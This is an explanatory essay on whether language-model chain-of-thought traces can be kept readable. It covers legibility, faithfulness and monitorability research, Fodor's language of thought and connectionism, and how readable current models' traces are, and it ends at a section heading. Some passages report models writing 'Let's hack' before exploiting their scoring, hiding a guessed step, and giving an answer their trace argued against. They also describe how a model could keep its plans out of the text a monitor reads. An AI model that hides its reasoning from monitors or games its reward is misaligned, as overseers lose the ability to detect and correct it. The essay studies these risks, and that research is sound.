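# Whether a learned system's reasoning can be kept readable in grammar and logic

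## What does it mean for a model's reasoning to be readable?

A large language model is a neural network, a program that uses billions of adjustable numbers to continue text one small piece at a time. Developers now train many of these models to write out their working before they answer. This working is called the model's chain of thought, and the chain of thought for a single problem is called a trace. Most traces look like ordinary prose or school arithmetic, so people read them to find mistakes, judge whether an answer deserves trust, and catch behaviour that the developers did not want. "Readable" can refer to several different properties, and how well a trace supports these uses depends on which of them it has.

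### How a model writes, and reads what it wrote

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The software splits rare words into pieces. In *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "trumpet" is one token, while "flugelhorn" is four ("fl", "ug", "el", "horn").

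Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe a layer of the Transformer, the usual design, as two additions to that vector. An attention step gathers information from this position and earlier ones in the text, and a feed-forward step then transforms the vector at its own position. If x is the vector that enters the layer, then x + A + F leaves it, where A and F are what the two steps contribute. The numbers that the network computes along the way are its activations. After the last layer the network turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token from that distribution and adds it to the end of the text, and the whole process runs again on the longer text. The probability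 of a complete text is therefore a product, with the bar meaning "given":

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Inside the network, information moves up through the layers and forward along the text. It never moves down. A result that appears in a late layer can reach the early layers again only if the model writes a token, because that token comes back in at the bottom. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought, which serves as the model's working memory. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to the notes a person jots down during a hard maths problem. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the argument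 into a quantity: the length of the longest computation a network can do without interpretable intermediate steps. (Latent reasoning, or "neuralese", is multi-step reasoning that stays in the activations, and designs that allow more of it weaken the argument.)

So on hard problems, some of the model's reasoning happens in the text, but a person may not be able to understand it. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could in principle use tokens whose meanings nobody can decode. They expect the text to be readable by default, because models first learn from human writing and tend to keep writing that way.

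### What training rewards

A model learns from human writing by learning to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Two later kinds of training shape its reasoning, and they grade different things.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example texts with the reasoning written out and adjust the model to assign a higher probability to each token of the examples, so the model is trained on the exact wording of the reasoning. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts and a program checks only the final answer, so the reward does not depend on whether the reasoning is clear or strange.

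In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes an unusually pure case, a model named R1-Zero that skipped supervised fine-tuning before its reinforcement learning. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. An attempt earned reward for a correct answer and for placing its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. The algorithm then scored each attempt against its group:

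advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training raised the probability of tokens in above-average attempts and lowered the probability of tokens in below-average ones. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning became hard to read in places, with English and Chinese mixed in the same trace.

The formula gives each whole attempt one score, so it reinforces a muddled or pointless line in a successful attempt as much as the line that solved the problem. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such training favours traces that help produce correct answers but doesn't require them to be valid derivations of those answers.

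### Where one could ask for structure

Someone who wants a model's reasoning to follow grammar and logic can require this of its written text, of a formal language it writes in, or of its activations. For written text, this means that the chain of thought stays in a language such as English, its sentences are grammatical, and its steps follow from one another. A formal language is an artificial notation with exact rules. In Lean, for example, a program called a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by those rules. Ordinary prose rarely allows such a mechanical check. Activations are harder to read because they are numbers with no obvious grammar, and researchers must work out what the numbers represent before they can ask whether anything in them behaves like a rule.

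### Six properties and three boxes of pens

Suppose a teacher has three boxes of four pens each and gives five away. Seven pens remain, and the four traces below all end with that answer.

- Trace (a): 3 × 4 = 12. 12 − 5 = 7.
- Trace (b): 3 + 4 = 7.
- Trace (c): pens the 12 vorl 12 of, away-ish 5 5 thus box 7.
- Trace (d): 3 × 4 = 12. 12 − 5 = 7. The text is the same as in (a), but the question came with a note that the answer is 7, and the model took its answer from the note.

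Assume that in (a) the model really did multiply and then subtract. Five properties then sort the traces as follows.

| Property | What it asks | (a) | (b) | (c) | (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | Does the text obey the grammar of its language? | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Valid | Does each step follow from the problem and the earlier steps, and do the steps lead to the stated answer? | yes | no | no | yes |
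| Legible | Can a given reader follow it? | yes | yes | barely | yes |
| Covering | Does it contain all the reasoning a reader needs to reach the answer? | yes | no | in part | yes |
| Faithful | Does it correctly report the computation that produced the answer? | yes | unknown | unknown | no |

Trace (b) adds the number of boxes to the number of pens per box, which is not a quantity the problem asks about, and it never uses the five pens the teacher gave away. If the teacher had given away six, the answer would be six, but trace (b) would still end in seven. It is the trace a hurried reader would accept, because its grammar, its sum and its answer are all correct.

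Puduppully and colleagues found traces of this sort in small models that they trained on iGSM, a set of artificial word problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step should use. Their checker parses a trace and then tests whether it defines every name before using it, whether each step uses the right quantities, whether the arithmetic is correct, and whether the last step defines the quantity asked for. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of those traces passed every check of syntax and arithmetic and failed only because they used the wrong quantities. The checker does not test whether a step adds or multiplies, so a trace can pass and still end in a wrong answer. It would reject trace (b) because the five is missing, but it would not flag the plus sign.

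Trace (c) is poorly written, but it contains both 12 and 5, and a model that reads its own text back could use them. Puduppully and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model on traces with 10% of the tokens shuffled. None of this model's traces passed the checker, but it answered 99.9% of problems of familiar length correctly, compared with 100% for a model trained on clean traces. Garbled text can evidently help a model, but the experiment doesn't establish how, and the model may have done much of the computation in its activations.

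A trace's legibility can also differ from its coverage. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) grades each from 0 to 4. A confused trace full of wrong turns can still score 4 for legibility if a person can follow it. A complete proof in a language other than the user's scores 0 for legibility but may score 4 for coverage, because a translator would find every step in it.

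The text alone cannot separate (a) from (d), because faithfulness is a relation between a trace and a computation. To establish it, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, require evidence that the activations encode what the step states and that this encoding helps cause the output. Emmons and colleagues don't measure faithfulness because, they say, nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) cites a wider definition by Barez and colleagues, which consists of procedural soundness, causal relevance and completeness, and so appears to include something like validity and coverage. The narrower meaning is more useful here because it allows a trace to report bad reasoning faithfully. For example, trace (b) is faithful if the model behind it did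 add three to four and got lucky.

Monitorability, the sixth property, is how well an observer can predict or detect some aspect of a model's behaviour from what the observer can see. It has no row in the table because it does not belong to a single trace. Li and colleagues count a behaviour as monitorable, for a given class of monitors, when a monitor in that class detects it more accurately than a simple baseline on held-out cases. A trace can therefore be enough to check one thing but not another. For example, a monitor reading the text of (d) can confirm that the arithmetic is right but cannot tell that the model used the note.

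Faithfulness and monitorability are different properties, because an accurate report of a model's reasoning can still be hard to monitor. Li and colleagues tested the link between them in both directions. They first had models analyse computer code for security flaws. Altering the activations along a direction associated with "this code has a vulnerability" changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is some evidence, though not strong, that the stated step connects to the computation. A jury of three AI models then graded the analyses, with access to the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. It graded only 42% of the main model's analyses correctly, whereas always choosing "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case the jury unanimously accepted a fluent explanation of a memory overflow that could not happen as described.

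Their other study gave models factual questions with hints from a supposed authority. A monitor correctly distinguished the cases where the hint had changed the answer from those where it had not, but a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, which makes the monitor's success less impressive. Seven different analyses of the activations failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The study still illustrates that an observer can detect an influence without any assurance that the trace reports it.

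### Readable to whom?

Whether reasoning is legible depends on who is reading it, and researchers have chosen different readers. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, say that earlier work defines the term inconsistently. Some researchers ask people whether they can interpret a trace. Emmons and colleagues are concerned with human readers but use an AI judge in their place. Others have an AI judge look for meaningless text, or test whether a weak model can use what a stronger one wrote to spot a bad response.

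Roytburg and colleagues also test whether a much weaker model can finish a problem when given only the beginning of a trace. The choice of reader makes a large difference. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, scored above 99% for legibility with the AI judge of Emmons and colleagues, but came eleventh of twelve on average success in the weaker-model test. Both results can be right, because a strong reader fills in a skipped step without noticing, as most adults would if trace (a) began at "12 − 5", while a weak reader gets stuck. The weaker-model test therefore measures coverage as well as legibility, and we can't tell from a low score which is missing.

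### The raw trace and the summary

Most people who use commercial models never see the trace. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, *Thinking*, says that the visible text is a summary written by a different model, that no setting returns the raw chain of thought, and that many models omit even the summary unless the user asks for it. According to *Reasoning models*, OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning tokens but provides a summary on request. Google also returns only summaries of its Gemini models' "raw thoughts," as its documentation calls them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*.

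Anthropic says that one reason it summarises reasoning is to prevent misuse, and that its summaries preserve the key ideas. They may well do so and still mislead someone who wants to judge the reasoning itself. Li and colleagues warn that a summary can drop the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a monitor would need, and can add coherence that the original lacked, though they did not test this. A summariser given trace (c) might well return "multiply the boxes by the pens, then subtract five". The user would then see a legible, valid trace, although trace (c) is neither legible nor valid.

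For this reason, Roytburg and colleagues compared only models whose raw traces they could obtain, which excluded GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash. Outside researchers who want to study raw reasoning mostly have to do the same. For the leading commercial models, they depend on special access or on what the developers choose to publish.

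## Why ask that reasoning follow a grammar or a logic, and why object?

A reader who has the raw trace must still decide what to require of it. Grammar determines what a line claims, and logic determines whether that claim follows from earlier lines. The requirement can be mild (plain English) or strict (only steps that a proof checker accepts). Its defenders usually rely on four premises, each of which holds only under certain conditions: readers can check steps one at a time, they can locate errors, people can contest decisions that affect them, and a weaker overseer can follow a stronger system.

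### What orderly steps make possible

A long argument can easily go wrong even when each step is reliable. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A reader who sees only the answer has to solve the problem again to check it. If the model writes out its steps, the reader can instead check whether each one follows, provided that the model also wrote down everything that step depends on. In "3 × 4 = 12. 12 − 5 = 7", for example, the second equation uses the 12 written in the first.

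Written steps also help to locate mistakes. A wrong answer of 8 to the pens problem doesn't show where the error is, but the steps "3 × 4 = 13. 13 − 5 = 8" point to the multiplication. That diagnosis is correct only if the written mistake caused the wrong answer.

To contest a decision, a person needs to know the reasons that actually produced it. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Suppose a model refuses a loan, and its trace lists the applicant's income as 24,000, below the required 25,000. She can produce a payslip showing 27,000. But if the refusal was really based on her postcode and her income played no part, the payslip won't change the decision.

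The premise about weaker overseers rests on the fact that checking is often easier than finding. Few people can factor 8,051 in their heads, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Proof checkers are an extreme case, since a fairly simple program can verify proofs it could never have found. There is no such assurance for prose, as the weaker-model test of Roytburg and colleagues showed, and many questions, such as whether a company should enter a new market, have no short check.

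So the four premises don't all require the same thing of a trace. A valid proof establishes its theorem however the model came by it, so a mathematician doesn't need the trace to be faithful. The loan applicant does, as does anyone who reads traces to find out what a model is doing.

### A safety opportunity that may not last

Korbak and colleagues focus on that last use in their 2025 position paper, which brought together researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They want developers to keep traces readable enough for an automated monitor to flag signs of intended misbehaviour, but they don't ask for proofs.

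They give two reasons to expect this to work. Models need the text as working memory on hard tasks (necessity), and they tend to write their reasoning out even when they don't have to (propensity). Models that exploit a flaw in their own scoring have often first written a phrase such as "Let's hack". Nobody knows how much of the success so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity. This matters because a later model with the same architecture could lose the propensity but would still need the text on hard tasks. Korbak (2025), in a talk that November titled *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, added that models struggle to suppress information in their reasoning even when instructed to.

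A model can write down a plan in its reasoning trace that it would never disclose in its answer. Outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't grade the trace, so the trace, like the activations, can hold material that the model would lose reward for showing to a user.

The same fact makes the opportunity fragile. Korbak and colleagues describe four ways to lose it:

- Developers may scale up outcome-based training until the text drifts away from legible English.
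- They may grade the trace directly, for brevity, style or inoffensiveness, and so teach the model to write reasoning that pleases the grader and no longer reflects how it decides.
- Pressure may reach the trace indirectly. The weights that produce the answer also produce the reasoning, so training the answer to look good can change both. Developers who use traces to find and patch loopholes may also, over many training runs, select for models whose traces give less away.
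- New architectures may do long reasoning in activations and have no need to write it down.

Reducing one of the first two dangers can increase the other, because the text may become unreadable if developers leave it alone and misleading if they correct it.

The paper therefore recommends that developers build evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in the system cards that accompany new models, and use the scores when they decide what to train and release. A developer might, for instance, go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training, or decide against an architecture that hides its reasoning. But the paper accepts that a developer could reasonably supervise the reasoning if doing so made a model much better behaved and only slightly less monitorable. It takes no position on showing raw traces to users. Users might report problems, but their complaints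 would also push companies to make the traces look safe.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) gives similar advice and warns that technical and commercial pressures could end this opportunity to monitor models' reasoning. The Forum is an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, which face those pressures themselves.

Supporters of the programme have modest hopes for it. In a forum post introducing the paper, Korbak and colleagues wrote that the measure improves safety in the medium term but might not scale to superintelligence, even one that still reasoned in English. They hope it will give people time to study capable models, practise safety techniques on easier cases, and get useful work out of models they don't fully trust.

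### Three objections

Language may be the wrong medium for reasoning. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, while an activation vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits. A network doesn't use all of that capacity, but the gap is still very large, and a model that must put each intermediate result into a word may lose information it needs. People don't recognise faces or catch balls by composing sentences. Strict rules have a poor record even with language itself. Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) observe in *Neuron* that rule-based systems coped with constrained, well-defined problems but not with the context-sensitivity of ordinary speech. Language models succeeded through statistical learning, which represents the variety of linguistic structure in one high-dimensional space. Requiring reasoning to follow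 rules could bring back the limits of the earlier systems.

This objection is strong against requiring every computation to be done in words, but weaker against requiring words only where a person needs to check something.

A second worry is performance. Let T be all the traces a model could write for a problem and C the ones that some rule permits. Because C is part of T,

best score within C ≤ best score within T

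A rule can therefore never make the best available trace better. But training never searches all of T, and a rule that steers a model away from nonsense can help it find a good trace sooner. Only experiments can show how much a given rule hurts performance on a given task.

Meaningful text may not be essential to good performance. The models that Puduppully and colleagues trained on shuffled traces lost almost no accuracy on problems of familiar length. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment from New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. William Merrill, who took part in it, told the magazine that nothing guarantees the chain "has to be meaningful in any sense". These results suggest that the demands of the task alone will not keep the text readable, though neither shows that readable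 text is harmful.

The most serious objection to the requirement is that orderly text gives readers false confidence. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier step in a reasoning trace influenced a later one. The experimenters established the true influence by changing steps and observing the effect on the rest, then asked participants to identify it in multiple-choice questions. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Phrases of doubt and sudden realisation make a trace feel like a record of thinking, but they gave participants little help in working out which steps depended on which. Barez and colleagues make a related argument in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025).

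Requiring reasoning to follow a grammar or logic can make this worse, because developers who reward the appearance of order may get traces that look better but are less informative. Korbak and colleagues accept that a harmless-looking trace is weak evidence that a model is harmless when the task doesn't force it to reason in text.

### Does "linguistic illegibility" make reading useless?

In *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, Mickens (2026) develops these doubts into an argument of principle. He uses "linguistic illegibility" to mean any case in which a model's text, or a language-labelled feature that researchers extract from its activations, fails to represent how the model thinks.

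1. A language model computes by doing mathematics on activations. Language appears only at the two ends, and the translation there loses information.
2. So the language that people read may always fail to match the computation.
3. So no safeguard that depends on reading it can ever be completely sound.
4. So the sandbox, the closed environment in which a model runs, needs protections that work without anyone reading the model's language at all.

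In computer security, a check is sound if it never passes a case it should stop. By that definition, the third step follows from the second, because one possible mismatch is enough to defeat a guarantee. The necessity argument can't restore the guarantee, because even if some reasoning must pass through the text, the text may still omit the incriminating part.

Reading reasoning traces can still be useful when it misses some harmful actions. Suppose that 100 of a model's 100,000 actions are harmful, and that a monitor reading the traces flags 80% of the harmful actions and 2% of the others. It flags 80 harmful actions and 1,998 harmless ones, so reviewers can catch four-fifths of the harmful actions by examining about 2% of the total. The monitor is unsound because it misses the other 20, but few security teams would switch it off.

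Mickens doesn't call for that either. He describes other safeguards as a "critical floor beneath linguistic monitoring", so the monitoring would stay in place.

His argument is stronger against the 80%. Testers measure a detection rate on the models and situations they have. If a later model learns to keep its plans out of the text, the rate can drop sharply without warning, and this is the case where detection matters most. Testing on models that try to hide their plans reduces this risk but does not remove it.

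As a minimum safeguard, Mickens favours taint tracking, in which software labels every piece of data that comes from the model and anything derived from it. A rule fixed in advance then keeps labelled data away from chosen parts of the system, such as the list of accounts that a company pays. The rule works the same way whether the model's reasoning is honest, deceptive or gibberish. But it protects only what somebody thought to list, and it can't judge the work that the model is allowed to do, so it wouldn't stop a subtly bad research plan sent through a permitted channel. Reading the model's reasoning is one of the few checks available for that kind of output.

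The practical disagreement with Korbak and colleagues is therefore small, because they too recommend monitoring only as an addition to other defences. Mickens adds a reason to build those other defences first.

His opening premise, however, would also apply to people. Neurons don't exchange English words, and speech loses much of the thinking behind it. The translation from thought to speech might still be close if thinking had the structure of language at every level. Philosophers and psychologists were arguing about whether it does long before language models existed.

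### The language of thought

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that thinking takes place in an inner system of symbols, often called mentalese, that is distinct from any spoken language. Fodor thought that infants and some animals must have something like it, since they think but cannot speak. Mentalese resembles a language because simple symbols combine by rules into complex ones, and because mental processes respond to how the symbols are arranged. For example, a mind can derive P from a symbol of the form "P and Q" by a rule that depends only on the form, whatever P and Q mean.

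The meaning of a complex symbol has to come from its parts. In *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, the philosopher Eric Lormand gives the example of "Mary loves John", whose meaning depends on the meaning of "loves" but not on that of "neighbor".

In the 1980s connectionism became a rival to this picture. It models the mind as a network of simple units joined by adjustable connections, and today's language models descend from it. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that both sides believe in mental representations. They said the two sides differ over whether those representations have symbolic parts and a syntax.

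Their main argument concerns systematicity, the way some abilities come with related ones. Anyone who can think that Ann loves Bo can also think that Bo loves Ann. This is easy to explain if the mind is a classical system, one that applies rules to symbols, because both thoughts use the same three parts and the same way of combining them. But a network with one unit for "Ann loves Bo" and another for "Bo loves Ann" could have the first unit and lack the second. If such networks were the right model of minds, we ought to meet people who can think one of the thoughts and not the other, and we don't.

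A connectionist could reply by building a network that contains parts and rules of combination, but Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that such a network merely implements a language of thought, much as silicon implements a computer program. *Systematicity redux*, a later paper by Fodor's ally Brian McLaughlin, argues that a connectionist theory is inadequate if it can't explain systematicity, and isn't an alternative to a language of thought if it explains systematicity by implementing one.

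### "Ann loves Bo" as a sum of products

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist on the connectionist side, tried to escape the dilemma with a method he set out fully in 1990, the tensor product representation. The problem is easy to see with vectors. Let

Ann = (1, 0), Bo = (0, 1), loves = (1, 1)

Adding the three gives (2, 2), and it gives (2, 2) for "Bo loves Ann" too. Plain addition loses track of who loves whom.

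Smolensky's solution gives each position in the sentence a vector of its own, called a role, and calls the words fillers. Take these roles:

agent = (1, 2, 2), verb = (2, 1, −2), patient = (2, −2, 1)

To bind a filler to a role, multiply every number in the filler by every number in the role. This is the tensor product, written ⊗, and here it produces a grid of two rows and three columns. The sentence is the sum of three such grids:

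S = Ann ⊗ agent + loves ⊗ verb + Bo ⊗ patient

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Ann ⊗ agent | 1, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| loves ⊗ verb | 2, 1, −2 | 2, 1, −2 |
| Bo ⊗ patient | 0, 0, 0 | 2, −2, 1 |
| Sum: "Ann loves Bo" | 3, 3, 0 | 4, −1, −1 |

The same recipe for "Bo loves Ann" gives (4, −1, −1) on top and (3, 3, 0) below, so the two sentences now differ.

We can also recover the parts from the sum. To find the agent, we multiply each row of the sum by the agent vector, number by number, add the products, and divide by 9, which is the agent vector multiplied by itself in the same way. The top row gives (3×1 + 3×2 + 0×2) ÷ 9 = 1, and the bottom row gives (4×1 − 1×2 − 1×2) ÷ 9 = 0. The result, (1, 0), is Ann. Doing the same with the patient vector gives (0, 1), which is Bo. Recovery is exact because the three role vectors are at right angles, so multiplying by one cancels the contributions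 of the other two.

A network can work on the sum without taking it apart. Multiplying by one fixed matrix swaps the agent and patient roles, turning "Ann loves Bo" into "Bo loves Ann", and the same matrix works for any other pair of names. Smolensky could therefore claim that the system's processing is sensitive to structure, although it never stores a row of symbols.

Fodor and McLaughlin answered him in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990). Anyone who writes "Ann loves Bo" on paper has also written "Ann". This makes "Ann" a classical constituent, a part that is physically present whenever the whole is and can therefore have effects. The grid doesn't contain Ann in this way. The 3 in its top left corner is the sum of a 1 from Ann and a 2 from "loves", and the network holds only the 3. They concluded that the products are just a mathematical description of the state and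 that the network's behaviour can't depend on them. They added that nothing compels a network to be systematic, since a designer could wire one that handles only the first sentence as easily as one that handles both.

Smolensky replied that the fillers and roles still explain what the network does, since they appear in an exact account of its behaviour whether or not each has its own location in the network. His critics' complaint that nothing forces a network to be systematic also applies to the classical systems they favour. As the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued, a classical system could have a grammar that generates "Ann loves Bo" and not the reverse. Symbols explain systematicity only with an added assumption about which rules the system has, and connectionists can ask to make a similar one. By 1994 connectionists had offered several models in answer to the challenge, but *On being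 systematically connectionist* (1994), by Lars Niklasson and Tim van Gelder, noted that it was generally unclear whether the models met it.

Language models have changed the dispute but not settled it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), by Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, concludes that these models often far exceed what critics predicted for non-classical systems. It starts from the sceptical hypothesis that they resemble Blockhead, an imaginary machine that talks sensibly by looking up stored replies. Ruling this out, it argues, requires careful study of how the models learn and what happens inside them.

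Their systematicity has also had odd gaps. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues trained models of that period on invented facts of the form "A is B" and found that they often couldn't answer questions that ran from B to A. The same models could reverse a fact when it was in their prompt. They could evidently represent both directions but didn't learn both from being trained on one, and the 1988 argument doesn't distinguish between these two abilities.

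### Thinking without words

In 2024 the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in *Nature* that language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought. Their main evidence comes from brain scans and from people with severe aphasia, who have lost much of their language after brain damage. In the scans, the areas that respond to spoken and written sentences respond little when people do arithmetic, solve logic puzzles or read computer code. Some people with severe aphasia still reason well. Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three such men in 2005. They had great trouble telling who did what to whom in a sentence whose nouns could be swapped, but they still understood that order matters in arithmetic and could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59.

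One reply is that these men had spent decades as fluent speakers before their injuries, so language may have built abilities that later survived without it. In 2005, Juliana Baldo and colleagues reported that other people with aphasia did worse on a card-sorting puzzle the more their language was impaired, and that healthy people found the puzzle harder when they had to keep repeating a meaningless syllable. Damage to neighbouring brain areas could explain the patients' results, but not why healthy people had more trouble. Inner speech seems to help with some problems, even if many others don't need it.

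In a newer reply, Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, treats the building of neural networks as a vast, unplanned experiment on what language does for a mind. Networks became good at general inference when developers trained them on text, and he attributes this to how abstractly and efficiently language encodes information. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026) offers a possible mechanism, borrowed from an earlier writer, Ingraham. Thoughts keep the relations that matter for a purpose and drop the rest, and language mirrors those relations, so people can sometimes use words as substitutes for thoughts. Ingraham's example is "The gostak distims the doshes". English speakers don't know what a gostak is, but they can infer that something distims the doshes.

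The evidence from AI is weak evidence about the medium, because a model trained on text learns from what people have already thought, and its success may owe more to the content of the text than to its form. In any case, Fedorenko and her colleagues accept that language is valuable for passing knowledge on. Their conclusion doesn't count against Fodor, whose mentalese is not a spoken language. Piantadosi himself has built models of concept learning that use a language of thought.

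### Reasons that people cannot see

People may be unable to report their thinking, whatever form it takes. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the best-known evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, yet shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it had affected them when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who only heard a situation described often gave the same reasons as the people who had been in it. They concluded that people explain their actions largely by applying common theories about why anyone would act that way, and have little direct view of their own thought processes.

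Critics have disputed how widely this applies. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the experimenters often asked about a difference between groups, which no individual in one group could have observed. In 2014 Ben Newell and David Shanks reinterpreted the stockings study. Shoppers who inspect the pairs from left to right, and switch to each new pair unless it seems worse, will end up choosing a pair on the right. They decide by comparing quality, as they report, and position affects the choice only through the order of inspection.

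The reply that matters most for traces is Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon's. *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) distinguishes explaining a choice afterwards from thinking aloud while working. Explaining requires an inference about causes, and people get it wrong. When people think aloud, they say what is already in their short-term memory. Their words can be good evidence of the information they are using, though they leave out whatever never enters that memory.

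A chain of thought looks more like thinking aloud, since the model writes it before the answer and can use it as memory. But unlike Ericsson and Simon's subjects, the model has been trained through millions of rewarded attempts, which could have shaped what it writes towards whatever produced a good score.

### Language-like, reportable, or forced into language

People arguing about readable reasoning often conflate three claims, none of which implies another: that thought is language-like, that a thinker can report it in language, and that somebody should force it into language.

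On Fodor's own theory, the first two can occur separately, because most mentalese would be unconscious. A mind could think in perfectly grammatical inner sentences and still give a false account of them. Conversely, the grid for "Ann loves Bo" has no classical constituents by Fodor and McLaughlin's standard, yet anyone who has the three role vectors can read the sentence out of it without error. This kind of reading needn't rely on the model's own account. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a programme for finding a system's beliefs and goals in its internal states.

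The third claim is about policy, and facts about the format of thought don't settle it. Courts require judges to publish their reasons, and this rule doesn't depend on any theory of how judges think. A judge may reach a verdict by hunch and find the argument later, but the rule is still worth having because an appeal court can test the argument. The rule offers little protection against a prejudice that the judge leaves out of the published reasons.

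The judge can finish thinking before writing a word, but a language model working on a hard problem has to think partly by writing. A rule about the text therefore affects the model's computation as well as its report, which strengthens the case for a rule but also makes the rule riskier. The rule makes the difficult steps easier to inspect if they still pass through the text, but if the model can carry them out in its activations, the rule may only tidy up the text that remains.

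## How readable is the reasoning that models now write?

The more readable a model's reasoning already is, the less need there is to force it into readable form. Researchers have measured readability by having a strong model grade traces, by cutting traces off where they stop making sense, and by handing unfinished traces to a weaker model. Their results differ widely. In October 2025, two studies reached nearly opposite conclusions about DeepSeek-R1, for a reason that had little to do with how R1 reasons.

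### High marks from a strong reader

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote a prompt that lets any capable language model grade reasoning traces for legibility and coverage. The prompt includes worked examples about a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, whose longest side is 5. A trace containing only the calculation √25 = 5 scores 4 out of 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it doesn't show where the 25 comes from. A dreamlike trace in which a swimmer sees sums in the clouds scores 2 on both. In another trace, the model gets 5 from the Pythagorean theorem, then rejects it in favour of a made-up "Newton's law of triangles". That trace still scores 4 on both, as long as the model's final answer is 5. A high score therefore means that a reader can find the necessary reasoning in the trace, even if the trace also contains bad reasoning.

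To check the grader, the team damaged good traces. They encoded some, rewrote others in an invented language, and in others replaced words with nonsense while keeping the grammar. Legibility scores fell to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. Deleting important steps lowered coverage scores but often didn't change legibility scores.

They then graded five models on four sets of hard problems, including graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and competition mathematics (AIME). They chose hard problems because a model may solve an easy one without needing its trace. They kept only the traces that led to correct answers, because a failing model often writes confusedly and the score would then partly measure ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main grader, and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated the grading as a check.

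| Model | Legibility | Coverage | Legibility, second grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7% | 96.7% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% | 93.6% |

R1's 99.2% means it lost about 3 of a possible 400 points per 100 traces. No trace from any model scored below 2 for legibility. The grader mostly flagged repetitive or convoluted reasoning, and R1 occasionally switched to Chinese. The second grader was harsher on R1 and Qwen3, more than doubling their shortfalls from a perfect score, but the two Google models' scores hardly changed. The team saw no substantial difference between the graders, and the overall results are similar, but gaps of a point or two between models probably mean little.

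The lapses in coverage were more worrying. Some GPT-OSS-120B traces left out the solution the model went on to give. Qwen3 sometimes appeared to guess at a crucial step and hide the guess. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes argued for one answer and then gave another. These cases were uncommon, and some may not have lowered the model's score, since the rubric doesn't penalise a trace merely for contradicting the answer.

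Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the grader's ability determines which steps a trace can skip without losing marks. They also say the scores measure default behaviour. A model trying to hide its reasoning would need a different test.

### R1 on a different server

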